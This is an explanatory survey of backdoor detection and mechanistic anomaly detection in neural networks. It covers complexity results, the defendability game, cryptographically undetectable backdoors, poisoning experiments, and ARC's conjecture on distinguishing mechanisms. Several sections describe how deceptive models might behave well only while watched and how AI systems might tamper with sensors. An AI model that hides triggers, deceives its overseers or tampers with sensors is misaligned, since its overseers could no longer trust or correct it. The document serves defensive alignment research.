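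Wurm proves that this search is Σ₂P-complete if the patch values come from a finite list. Σ₂P is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes defined by how often a question alternates between "there is" and "for every". The proof splits a formula's variables into those that the patch sets and the rest, and builds a network that gives the chosen label exactly when some clause is false. A patch of zeros and ones is then a trigger if and only if the values it sets make the formula unsatisfiable. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt, no method that makes polynomially many calls to an ordinary verifier is always correct.

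It is an open question whether the problem is equally hard if the patch can take any real values. Practical searches often allow real values so that they can follow gradients, but this can produce false triggers. Wurm's example is a network for the single clause (U or not U or U), which is always true. A patch value of 1/2 makes both U and not U count as false, so a continuous search reports a trigger, although neither 0 nor 1 is a trigger. Wurm suggests that this may be why such searches reconstruct triggers that match no planted backdoor.

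These are worst-case results, so an inspector might still do well on the models people actually train or tamper with. Cryptographic constructions that hide a backdoor from every efficient inspection are a separate obstacle, and, as Wurm notes, neither kind of result implies the other.

### One input at run time

In use, the vault network receives one input at a time. A single forward pass computes b(x), and a positive value means the branch fired. An input that fires the branch already contains a satisfying assignment, so the detector does not have to search for one.

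The NP-hardness argument therefore no longer applies. Checking whether a given neuron is on for a given input is in P, as is any other test that runs in polynomial time on the network's internal values and a set of trusted examples, so none of these tests can be NP-hard unless P = NP. The question in ARC's original proposal is whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason on a given input. That question would also be in P if somebody could express "normal reason" as such a test.

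Detection can become hard again if the detector has only part of the input. If half of x has not yet arrived and the detector must decide whether the branch might fire, it faces a new SAT problem over the remaining variables. The definition of an anomaly can also make detection hard. If an output counts as anomalous when no normal explanation for it exists, checking this may require a search over possible explanations, even when the input is fixed.

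If we know which neuron is the branch, we can also add a guard that withholds the output whenever b(x) is positive. The guarded network never releases an output to which the branch contributed. We can prove this immediately for every input, without knowing whether the formula is satisfiable or whether any input triggers the guard. So even when the original network is hard to verify, we can build a modified one that is easy to verify.

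### Recognising a branch that nothing labels

Outside constructed examples, the defender doesn't know which neuron to watch. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) formalizes the task. The defender has the trained weights and a set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally, but no information about how the model was trained. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the output comes from mechanisms consistent with those examples. The paper proposes a method based on influence functions, which measure how much two examples depend on the same parameters.

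*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) includes a similar setting, in which detectors learn only from trusted data. They record a language model's internal activations on trusted prompts and model how those activations are distributed so they can identify unusual ones.

Such methods would handle the vault network easily. For a random assignment, each literal unit is on half the time. Each overflow unit is on if at least two of its clause's three literals are true, which also happens half the time if the clause's variables are all different. After a thousand random trusted inputs, all of these neurons will almost certainly have been both on and off. If satisfying assignments are rare, b will never have been on. A detector that flags any neuron's first activation would then alert exactly when the branch fires, at least on inputs of zeros and ones.

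The task can be even simpler. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) presents a class of functions in which each function's description lists one exceptional input and its output, so the detector only has to compare the new input with the listed one.

They also present a formula, found by Thomas Read, in which the anomaly leaves no trace at any single step. The ordinary function of n true-or-false inputs is "xₙ₋₁ and xₙ". The modified version keeps a running value c, which starts as x₁ and changes at each step k from 2 to n − 1:

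c becomes (c or (xₙ and xₖ)) and xₖ

The final c is the output. If xₙ is true, c equals xₖ after every step, so the output is xₙ₋₁, which is correct. If xₙ is false, c stays true only as long as every variable so far has been true. So the two functions differ on only one assignment, where xₙ is false and every other variable is true.

On this input, every "and" and "or" receives a combination of values that it also receives on at least an eighth of random inputs. The value of c is often true at any given step, usually because xₙ is true. On the exceptional input it is true because x₁ was true and the chain passed that value along, but no single step shows where the value came from. A detector that looks for unusual activity at individual gates would therefore miss this input.

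Rewriting the formula makes the mechanism visible. The modified function is equivalent to

(x₁ and x₂ and … and xₙ₋₁) or (xₙ₋₁ and xₙ),

and the first bracket is true on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs. Comparing c directly with xₙ near the end of the chain would also work, because c is almost never true there when xₙ is false. A detector could check every pair of values in this formula, but other formulas might spread the evidence over larger groups, and the number of groups grows quickly with their size. Christiano and colleagues take the example as a sign that a defence for formulas might have to rewrite them first.

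### Whether anyone can build the detector

A good detector may exist for a network even if nobody has a way to build it. One claim is that some fast program can take an input and report which mechanism the network used. A stronger claim is that a fast procedure can produce such a program for any given network. A developer with a newly trained model needs something like the stronger claim to be true, because they have to find the program before they can use it.

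In the vault network, a detector can be fast to run but hard to build. Suppose the formula has exactly one satisfying assignment. A program that rounds any fractions in x and compares the result with this assignment detects the branch almost instantly, but writing the program requires solving the formula. A program that checks whether b is positive works equally well, and anyone who knows what b does can write it in one line. The difficulty of building one detector is therefore weak evidence that every detector is difficult to build.

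ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* separates finding an explanation for a model's behaviour from checking whether a particular instance is "because of" that explanation. ARC expects the checking to be difficult but possible, and considers finding the explanation the main technical risk.

### When a run-time verdict is enough

Checking for anomalies at run time is enough if the result arrives while someone can still block the output, and if blocking it is safe. A chatbot's answer, for example, can usually wait for a check. Christiano and colleagues consider a more worrying case, a model that behaves cooperatively only while there are subtle signs that it is in training. They consider run-time detection appropriate here because developers can monitor the model in use or modify it beforehand.

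Blocking is harder if the model controls something. An aircraft controller cannot simply withhold its advice in mid-flight, so it needs a safe fallback. An attacker who knows an input that triggers the branch could also send that input repeatedly to keep the system off. If an agent is doing a long task, the detector has to check each action before the agent takes it, because an alarm about the final report would come too late to save files the agent had already deleted.

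Some decisions have to come before any input arrives. A regulator deciding whether to approve a model may want to know how often it will fail, and a detector that has not yet raised an alarm cannot provide that estimate. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the detector, so the protection has to come from the network itself.

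## Detecting a trigger on a given input

Checking one input at run time avoids the NP-hardness of verification, but a reliable check may not exist. The vault network was easy to monitor because a single neuron showed whether the branch had fired, but an attacker could rewrite the network so that no neuron shows this. Christiano and colleagues study whether a defender can still recognise the trigger, using a game that does not require defining a mechanism. Their concern is deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later.

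The defender in this game always has a particular input to judge. Without one, detection can be computationally infeasible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can backdoor some models in a way that no efficient inspection of the model will reveal.

### The moves of the game

The game is played within a fixed class of functions, such as all decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves. Each function takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1. A small number ε limits how much the attacker may change.

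1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws an input x* from D. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. The two functions must differ at x*, but a random input from D may reveal a difference with probability at most ε.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with the trigger x*.
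5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting is correct for the original function and rejecting is correct for the backdoored one.

The defender sees the complete description of one function and can draw more inputs from D, but never sees the other function. If the attacker breaks the rules in step 3, the defender wins whenever the coin selects f*. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

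In the vault example, f would be a network that always reports whether the diamond is there, and f* would be a network with the extra branch. A trigger is an input on which the diamond is missing and the branch fires. The game leaves out the case where the branch fires while the diamond is present, because both networks output 1.

### Why chance has to pick the trigger

The order of the first three moves matters a great deal. Christiano and colleagues show this with a simple class of functions, each of which outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Let D be uniform, so every input is equally likely.

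If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, they could choose an original function that outputs 1 only at x* and a backdoored function that outputs 1 only at another random input b. The two functions differ on just two inputs, and the backdoor removes an exception at x* instead of adding one there. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender receives a function with one randomly placed exception and an unrelated random input. The two cases are almost identical, so even unlimited computing power would not help the defender.

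In the actual game, the attacker has to commit to f first. If f's exception is at a, the trigger x* will almost certainly be somewhere else, so f(x*) = 0 and f* has to be the only function in the class that outputs 1 at x*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the output is 1, and will be wrong with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

### What a defender with unlimited time can do

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its functions produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones on that set. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The class of functions with one exception has VC dimension 1, because it can give any single input either label but no function in it outputs 1 on two inputs. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's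 *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence for a class of VC dimension d is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Their proof puts the best failure probability between (d − 1)ε/2 and 15dε, up to the 1/2 that guessing achieves. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. If ε is one in a thousand, the attacker can hold every defender to barely more than 50%.

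The attacker takes d inputs that the class shatters. One is common under D, and each of the others appears with probability ε and gets a random label from f. If the randomly drawn trigger is one of these rare inputs, the attacker flips its label and changes nothing else. The labels are still random after the flip, so the defender can only guess on the rare inputs.

The defender's method is to relearn the function and take a vote:

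1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function under suspicion.
2. Using only these examples, predict the output on the given input.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh examples.
4. Reject if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual output.

This works because a small batch of examples usually contains none of the attacker's changes. Each example has a changed label with probability at most ε, so in at least four batches out of five, every label matches f's. A learner trained on such a batch tends to predict f(x*), which differs from f*(x*). Larger batches would give more accurate predictions, but would also include changed labels more often.

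With d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, each batch contains about 200,000 examples. At that size, a prediction method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 errs on at most 0.5% of inputs. With 2,000 batches, the chance that contaminated batches cast a quarter of the votes is below 0.005%. The remaining failure probability is at most 1% for ordinary inputs and 2% for triggers, which averages to the 1.5% above. Adding more votes does not reduce this probability, because the predictions from every batch may be wrong on the same hard input.

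Relearning is a form of regularisation because it replaces a strange function with a similar but more typical one. Christiano and colleagues analyse another form, in which the defender draws a single function h at random from the class, with a probability that falls exponentially with distance from the suspect function. The defender rejects the given input if h and the suspect function give different outputs on it. If f and f* differ on a share ε of inputs, swapping one for the other changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a limited factor, about 7 at the setting used in the proof. So if functions drawn from around f rarely get x* wrong, those drawn from around f* rarely do either.

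The bound for this method is worse by a logarithmic factor and depends on suitable starting weights for the functions. But the method needs only one draw, which a developer might approximate by adding random noise to a trained network's weights. That would take much less computation than training thousands of new networks.

### Learning gives a fast defence, but is not always necessary

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if some polynomial-time method wins with probability 1 − δ whenever ε is below a fixed inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ.

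Any class that a fast algorithm can learn has this property. Under the standard definition, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a learner receives random labelled examples of an unknown function from the class. With high probability, it outputs a program that agrees with the function on almost all inputs from the same distribution. The defender can use a polynomial-time PAC learner for the predictions and vote as before.

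The converse is false, at least in a model of computation where every program can access a shared source of random bits. One counterexample is a class of 2ⁿ functions, each with its own random table of outputs. No polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions. But any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find an f* close to f, and a defender who always accepts will win.

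This defence is trivial because the attacker has no permitted way to insert a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues fix that by letting each description also list one exceptional input, as in the class from the previous section. The attacker can then always insert an exception, but the defender can find it in the description. They conjecture that pseudorandom functions, which ordinary programs can compute, could replace the shared random source. No one has yet found a natural class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

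### Obfuscation defeats every fast defender

There is probably no fast defence for general programs. Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates, are not efficiently defendable if two cryptographic tools exist. In their construction, f and f* differ only on the trigger, so ε = 2⁻ⁿ, yet no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing.

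One assumption is that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. They can be used to build a *puncturable* pseudorandom function. Anyone with the secret key can compute this function, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. The key's owner can also "puncture" the key at one input. The punctured key still gives the right output everywhere else, but the output at the punctured input looks random even to someone who holds the punctured key.

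The other assumption is that an efficient method of indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Such a method rewrites programs so that if two programs have the same size and behaviour, no efficient observer can tell their rewritten forms apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed one in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions.

The attacker's original function is an obfuscated program that computes the pseudorandom function with the full key. The backdoored function is an obfuscated program that contains the key punctured at x* and a stored output for x*, which is the wrong one. To see why a fast defender cannot distinguish the two situations in the game, we can move from one to the other in small steps:

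1. Start with the original function and a fresh random input.
2. Replace the fresh input with the trigger. The attacker chose f before chance drew x*, so x* is just another random input, and nothing has changed.
3. Replace the program with one that uses the punctured key and stores the *correct* output for x*. Its behaviour is the same as before, so the obfuscation hides the replacement.
4. Replace the stored output with the wrong one. Without the full key, the correct output looks like a coin flip, so a fast defender cannot tell whether the stored bit is right.

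A fast defender that could distinguish the last situation from the first would have to detect at least one of these changes. Detecting the third would break the obfuscation, and detecting the fourth would break the pseudorandom function.

The same problem arises for ReLU networks, because they can simulate circuits. If a and b are bits, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and 1 − a computes "not a". We can therefore translate any circuit into a ReLU network one gate at a time. A fast detector for all polynomial-size ReLU networks would also work for translated circuits.

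Unlike the NP-hardness of verification, this obstacle affects typical instances, with a random key and a random trigger. It also requires stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. The existence of one-way functions implies P ≠ NP, but the converse is not known to hold.

The code contains all the information the defender needs to win, but extracting it takes too long. A circuit described in a million bits belongs to a class of VC dimension at most a million. With inputs of 100 bits, ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the relearning defender with unlimited time would fail with probability at most about 10⁻²³.

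### Decision trees give the trigger away

The theorem covers the class of all polynomial-size circuits, so narrower classes may still be defendable. Decision trees are the best example. To evaluate one, we start at the root, look up the input bit named there, go left if it is 0 and right if it is 1, and repeat this at each node until we reach a leaf, which holds the output. The depth of a leaf is the number of different bits we look up on the way to it.

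Christiano and colleagues show that when inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the given input reaches. For example, if trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, the defender rejects the input when that leaf is at depth 30 or more.

False alarms are rare because a random input reaches any particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. With 1,000 leaves, the chance of reaching any leaf at depth 30 or more is at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, which is just below one in a million.

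Missed triggers are equally rare. Consider all the inputs that reach the same leaf as x* in both the original tree and the backdoored tree. The two trees give different outputs on all of them, so they make up at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of all inputs. If the two leaves have depths k and k*, fixing at most k + k* bits is enough to reach both, so these inputs make up at least 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs. Therefore k + k* is at least 60, and one of the leaves has a depth of at least 30. The leaf in the original tree is almost never that deep, because the attacker chose that tree before x* was drawn at random. The deep leaf is therefore almost always the one in the backdoored tree, which the defender checks.

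Checking the leaf that an input reaches takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, and the defender needs no other inputs. A learner would need many, and Christiano and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm that learns such trees from uniformly random examples alone. Polynomial-time learning becomes possible if the learner can choose the inputs, as a defender who holds the tree can, but it is still much slower than checking one leaf.

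The argument depends on the input bits being independent. If they are correlated, two shallow leaves can overlap on very few inputs, and the backdoored tree need not contain a deep leaf. The check also cannot distinguish a backdoor from a legitimate rule for a rare situation, since both may be at a deep leaf. This hardly matters in the game, where clean inputs are random, but a real system may encounter rare situations when its decisions matter most.

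### From trees to formulas

Christiano and colleagues call the depth check a *mechanistic* defence because it uses how the function computes its output on the given input. They hope to find similar defences for richer classes, but Read's formula from the previous section shows that looking for unusual activity at each gate will not be enough.

That formula has one fixed trigger, whereas the game requires an attack that works for random ones. Negating some of the first n − 2 variables adapts it to any trigger in which xₙ₋₁ is true and xₙ is false, which is a quarter of all inputs. A defender who only checks how common each gate's value is would miss those triggers and so lose at least an eighth of all games.

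It is not known whether a better method exists. Christiano and colleagues ask whether polynomial-size formulas, which can compute the same functions as circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of n, are efficiently defendable. The obfuscation theorem does not answer this question because its circuits may be deep. Relearning is unlikely to help, since no fast algorithm can learn such formulas if computing discrete cube roots, a number-theoretic problem, is hard. A defence would have to exploit the structure of the formula, and would provide a natural example of a class that is easier to defend than to learn.

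### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot recognise a trigger may still be able to make it harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

The simplest case is a model that should compute a straight line, such as 3x + 1. Suppose an attacker has changed its output at x = 5 to 100. We can recover the correct output by querying the model at two random points. If it outputs 4 at x = 1 and 10 at x = 3, the line through these points gives the correct value of 16 at x = 5. The attacker may have corrupted the output at one of the random points too, so we repeat this with other pairs and take the median.

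Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to linear functions of n variables. Their method picks two random points on a line through the given input, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the allowed inputs. The model is accurate on most inputs, so it is probably accurate at both points, wherever the attacker has hidden the backdoor. The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

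This method loses accuracy because random points in high dimensions tend to lie far from the given input, so extending the line magnifies small errors. Guaranteeing an answer within δ requires a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of variables. With 100 variables, the model must be 2,000 times more accurate than the answer. A refined method reduces this loss if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

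Randomised smoothing, a common defence against small malicious changes to an input, queries the model at points near the input and combines the results. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's outputs throughout the neighbourhood of one input, with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy. Spreading the queries over the whole input space avoids this weakness.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to clean an entire model if the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether an even or odd number of certain bits are 1. In a Fourier-heavy function, every parity that appears has a substantial weight. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits are examples. The method finds the parities with large weights in the suspect model, then estimates their weights again from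 clean labelled data. A model that is accurate on average must contain all the parities in the Fourier-heavy function, so the attacker has no useful influence on the result.

These guarantees require knowing something about the truth that the model is supposed to capture, namely that it is close to linear, polynomial or Fourier-heavy. They require nothing from the model except good average accuracy, which a few random tests can confirm. The threat is also different from the one in the game of Christiano and colleagues:

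| | Defendability game | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who determines the correct function? | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input? | Chance | The attacker |
| Can the defender read the model's code? | Yes | Only queries are needed |
| What must the defender produce? | A verdict on whether the input is a trigger | An output that hardly depends on whether the model has a backdoor |

The mitigated output is accurate on average, but it may be wrong on the given input, though not in a way the attacker chose. Nobody has shown that the correct behaviour of a language model has the structure these methods need. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) continues the comparison between detecting bad inputs and mitigating their effects.

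### Backdoors that enter through training data

The attacker in the obfuscation theorem writes the backdoored function directly, but many real attackers can only poison the training data, by adding examples that teach the model to misbehave on certain inputs. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the obfuscation barrier does not arise with poisoning, as long as the rule that defines a trigger enters training only through the labels of the examples.

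If training on labelled examples produces a model that misbehaves on triggers and behaves normally otherwise, the training procedure has learned the rule that distinguishes triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to get their own test for triggers. It also follows that poisoning cannot install a rule that no fast algorithm can learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker kept part of the rule for triggers secret. In the easy version, an input was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, it was a trigger if the weighted sum of its numbers, using 16 secret weights, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table gives the accuracy on new inputs after training with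 10,000 triggers. Guessing scores 50%.

| Rule | Attacker's models | Defender's models |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly. They had memorised many examples without learning the rule.

The main weakness is the assumption that the defender has labelled triggers. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the defender sees one suspicious input and does not know whether it is a trigger. Kaneko also tried to obtain triggers from the backdoored model itself, using an existing search method. The search worked when a trigger had to contain up to eight particular strings, but most runs failed when it had to contain ten. The theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights or tailor the poisoned inputs to a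 secret key.

### How far the analogy with deceptive alignment goes

ARC treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor. The original function corresponds to a reliably cooperative model, the backdoored function to a deceptive one, and the trigger to an input that reveals that training is over. In this analogy, the adversary is the training process rather than a human attacker.

Under the theorem about unlimited computation, the relearning defender wins when ε, the share of inputs on which a deceptive model differs from a cooperative one, is small compared with 1/d. Training seems likely to keep ε that small. If ε were well above 1/d, the difference would show up repeatedly in a training set with about as many examples as the model has parameters, and training would remove it.

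But ARC doubts that relearning would work against deception. In the game, the trigger is chosen at random, so a fresh batch of examples probably misses it. A deceptive model's triggers instead depend on its own reasoning about whether it is in training. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, training a new model on its outputs could easily produce another. Many other kinds of regularisation may also favour deception, because a general strategy of pursuing some goal and cooperating while watched could be simpler than a long list of specific good habits.

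The obfuscation theorem is also an imperfect guide to trained networks, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a punctured pseudorandom function inside an obfuscated program. However, trained networks are hard for people to understand, so one could hide a trigger in a looser sense without any cryptography. Unlike the defender in the game, a developer can also observe how training produced the network, which may make detection easier.

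ARC proposes several changes to the game that would bring it closer to deceptive alignment. The original function could come from training on a dataset. The attacker could choose the trigger, provided it satisfies a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Other versions would limit the attacker's computing power or let the defender see the attacker's computation.

Mechanistic defences might carry over better than relearning, because they do not depend on training a second model that stays honest. If a deceptive model has to detect that training is over, some part of its computation does this on the trigger and is inactive on most other inputs. A detector that recognised this part could flag the trigger however it arose. Christiano and colleagues say they lack examples of such defences, and the depth check for decision trees is still far from a method for neural networks.

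## Whether two different mechanisms can always be told apart

A mechanistic defence needs a fast algorithm that can recognise the difference between the usual mechanism and the one behind a trigger. For decision trees, checking the depth of a leaf is enough. In 2022, Paul Christiano asked whether something similar holds in general, in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) report *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* ARC hoped at the time that some efficient algorithm can distinguish any two mechanisms that are different enough, and he called this its "plan A".

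A counterexample would be a function that can output 1 for either of two clearly different reasons, with no known efficient algorithm for telling which reason applies to a given input. Christiano had no counterexample, but he still put the chance at only about 20% that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The second condition matters because a theorem about distinct mechanisms would not help if tampering did not count as a distinct mechanism.

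### A test that primes and a few other numbers pass

Christiano's best candidate for a hard case comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. We pick a random whole number a below n and compute the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Most composite numbers fail within a few tries. For n = 15 and a = 2, for example, 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2, so 15 is not prime. Repeated squaring makes the test fast even for very large numbers. Computing a⁵⁶¹ takes only nine squarings and three other multiplications.

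However, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes the test for every a, because a^561 and a have the same remainder modulo 3, 11 and 17, and therefore modulo 561. If one of these primes p divides a, both remainders modulo p are 0. If p does not divide a, then a^(p−1) ≡ 1 modulo p. Here p − 1 is 2, 10 or 16, each of which divides 560, so a^560 ≡ 1 modulo p, and multiplying by a gives a^561 ≡ a modulo p.

Mathematicians call such numbers Carmichael numbers. A number n without repeated prime factors passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. The test gives the same output for primes and Carmichael numbers, but a prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself, while a Carmichael number meets it because the divisibility happens to hold for each of its several prime factors.

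Carmichael numbers are rare. Below one billion there are about 51 million primes and only 646 Carmichael numbers, so someone who saw random numbers pass the test could reasonably explain it with the concept "prime". But if we use the test to search for a prime with an additional property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may return a Carmichael number. As an extreme example, we might search for a prime that is larger than 17 and divisible by 17. No such prime exists, but 561 passes the test and is divisible by 17.

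In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to a prediction that cameras will show smiling people. Primes correspond to people who really are happy, and Carmichael numbers to tampered cameras. If we use the predictor to search for actions that lead to smiling faces, we may get tampering, even though nothing in the predictor distinguishes the two cases. Christiano finds this very strange, since the AI system would in some sense not "know" whether it was tampering. He argues that we should still try to prevent the tampering, because the consequences would be just as bad.

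One reader objected that this is only a lack of capability, which developers could fix by adding the new kind of tampering to the training data. Christiano replied that a system can exploit a difference it cannot recognise. It can try one action after another until it predicts a good-looking result, just as a program can try random numbers until one passes the Fermat test. Moreover, more training data would help only if somebody could label the new cases correctly.

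### Why the better test does not follow from the weaker one

Primality is not a counterexample to the conjecture, because fast tests can expose Carmichael numbers. The Miller–Rabin test does so with almost the same calculation. For 561, it starts from 2^560 = 1 modulo 561 and repeatedly halves the exponent, so each result is a square root of the one before. Modulo a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, because a prime that divides s² − 1 = (s − 1)(s + 1) must divide one of the factors.

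The first halving gives 2^280 = 1 modulo 561, which is consistent with a prime, so the test halves the exponent again and gets 2^140 = 67. But 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 other than 1 and −1. No such root exists modulo a prime, so 561 cannot be prime.

| | 563 | 561 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime factors | 563 | 3, 11 and 17 |
| Fermat test | Passes for every a | Passes for every a |
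| Reason | 562 divides 562 | 2, 10 and 16 divide 560 |
| Halving the exponent, with a = 2 | 2^281 = −1 | 2^280 = 1, then 2^140 = 67 |
| Miller–Rabin result | Consistent with a prime | Not prime |

67 is 1 modulo two of the prime factors, 3 and 11, but −1 modulo the third, 17. Squaring it makes all three remainders 1. The Fermat test uses only the final result, after this squaring, so it misses the evidence that the number is composite.

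The improvement, which looks small with hindsight, depends on a fact about square roots that the Fermat test doesn't use, and Christiano sees no obvious way to derive the better test automatically. The same is true of a second test, a randomised version of the AKS test, which replaces a with a + X, where X is a variable. If n is prime, (a + X)ⁿ equals a + Xⁿ modulo n, because n divides all the coefficients in between. For n = 561 and a = 1, the coefficient of X³ leaves a remainder of 187 rather than 0, so 561 is composite. Expanding the whole polynomial would take too long for large n, so the test keeps it short by setting Xʳ = 1 for some small r.

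Both tests are more complex than the Fermat test, so a training process might learn the Fermat test long before either of them. Christiano would like a way to specify a stronger test using fewer additional parameters than the Fermat test itself requires, for instance by identifying parts of the Fermat test to randomise. He considers this plausible, especially for AKS. This would not settle the matter, because one learning problem might be easier for gradient descent than the other even if their solutions were equally short.

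The history is also discouraging, since Pierre de Fermat stated the theorem behind his test in 1640 but the stronger probabilistic tests date from the 1970s. An automatic method for strengthening the Fermat test would have to rediscover something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers, which Christiano calls "a tall order". He chose the example because it seemed the most hopeless case, and says a solution would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the whole conjecture.

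The difficulty of finding a discriminator is one of his two reasons for doubt. If a stored exception counts as a separate mechanism, the obfuscation theorem from the previous section probably rules out a fast method for finding discriminators for arbitrary circuits. The theorem does not settle whether every circuit has one.

His other reason is the conjecture's scope. A statement about all circuits would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and he knows of nothing similar in mathematics. Calculations often reveal that some structure exists without revealing the structure itself. The Fermat test, for example, can prove that a number is composite without finding any of its factors. So hidden structure could perhaps affect a circuit's output without being detectable, although that seems odd.

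Christiano's other example uses a determinant to test whether a matching exists. Suppose we want to assign two workers to two jobs, one each. We make a 2 × 2 table with a random number wherever a worker can do a job and a zero everywhere else. The determinant is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other. Each diagonal represents one way to assign the workers, and its product is zero if either worker can't do the job given. So if the determinant is not zero, at least one complete assignment exists, but we can't tell which one from the determinant alone. The same test works for much larger tables.

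These examples weaken the intuition behind the conjecture but do not refute it. The lack of a known counterexample is only weak evidence for the conjecture, because "distinct mechanisms" has no precise definition. Without one, few people can search for a counterexample, and supporters could always change what counts as distinct to exclude any that is found.

### What would fail if the conjecture is false

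If some mechanisms are impossible to distinguish efficiently and sensor tampering is among them, mechanistic anomaly detection cannot solve the problem on its own. Christiano argues that most other approaches to alignment would be in trouble too:

- Training a model to answer questions honestly would fail, because gradient descent cannot learn to recognise tampering if no efficient way to recognise it exists.
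- Interpretability could help find a discriminator that training misses, but not one that does not exist.
- Debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, would fail if the best plans came from an opaque predictor whose reasons nobody could distinguish. The result might be a system that is safe but less capable than its competitors.
- Recursive reward modelling, in which people evaluate AI systems with the help of other AI systems, could still work if the evaluators could protect the sensors.

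Studying how training shapes a model's habits and values would not avoid the problem either, if planning with an opaque predictor is an effective way to make decisions. However, Christiano thinks these issues might remain manageable for a long time, possibly even for fairly superhuman systems.

His first fallback is to make tampering harder than doing the task properly. Developers could install many redundant sensors and use AI systems to look for weaknesses in them. They could reject any particular set of recorded actions and observations that might involve tampering, without needing a sensor that reliably detects every AI rebellion. One reader suggested putting a security tag inside the diamond that continually proves it holds a secret key. Replacing the diamond would then require extracting the key between two camera frames. This might protect a diamond, but it is hard to see what the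 equivalent tag would be for human wellbeing.

Christiano has two worries about relying on hardened sensors. A "sensor reading" might mean whatever ends up in a dataset, which a successful rebellion could change afterwards. He also thinks a world would be unstable if only the balance of physical power stopped its most capable systems from tampering.

The second fallback relies on the difference between accidental and deliberate tampering. If sensors are robust enough, random actions will almost never fool them, and only a system that is "trying" to tamper will succeed. The part of the system that proposes actions may then have to represent the difference between tampering and real success, even if the predictor does not. Christiano regards this inference about the proposer as the main obstacle, because a proposer might find successful plans without distinguishing how they succeed. But he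 notes that the primality example does not easily carry over to this setting, so it may be a different problem.

A third possibility is to define what it means for an AI system to "know" that it is tampering, build detectors for knowing tampering, and check that the system understands enough for the detectors to work. A model with a detailed mechanical understanding of cameras and people might never have the same problem as the Fermat test.

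### What should count as a different mechanism

Even a proof of the conjecture would not settle which differences matter. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that a useful boundary exists. A new way of defending the diamond, such as a swarm of nanobots, can look as abnormal as tampering, and Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition would accept the defence but flag the tampering. He expects false alarms even when a robber brings a different kind of drill, though other ARC researchers expect them only in stranger situations.

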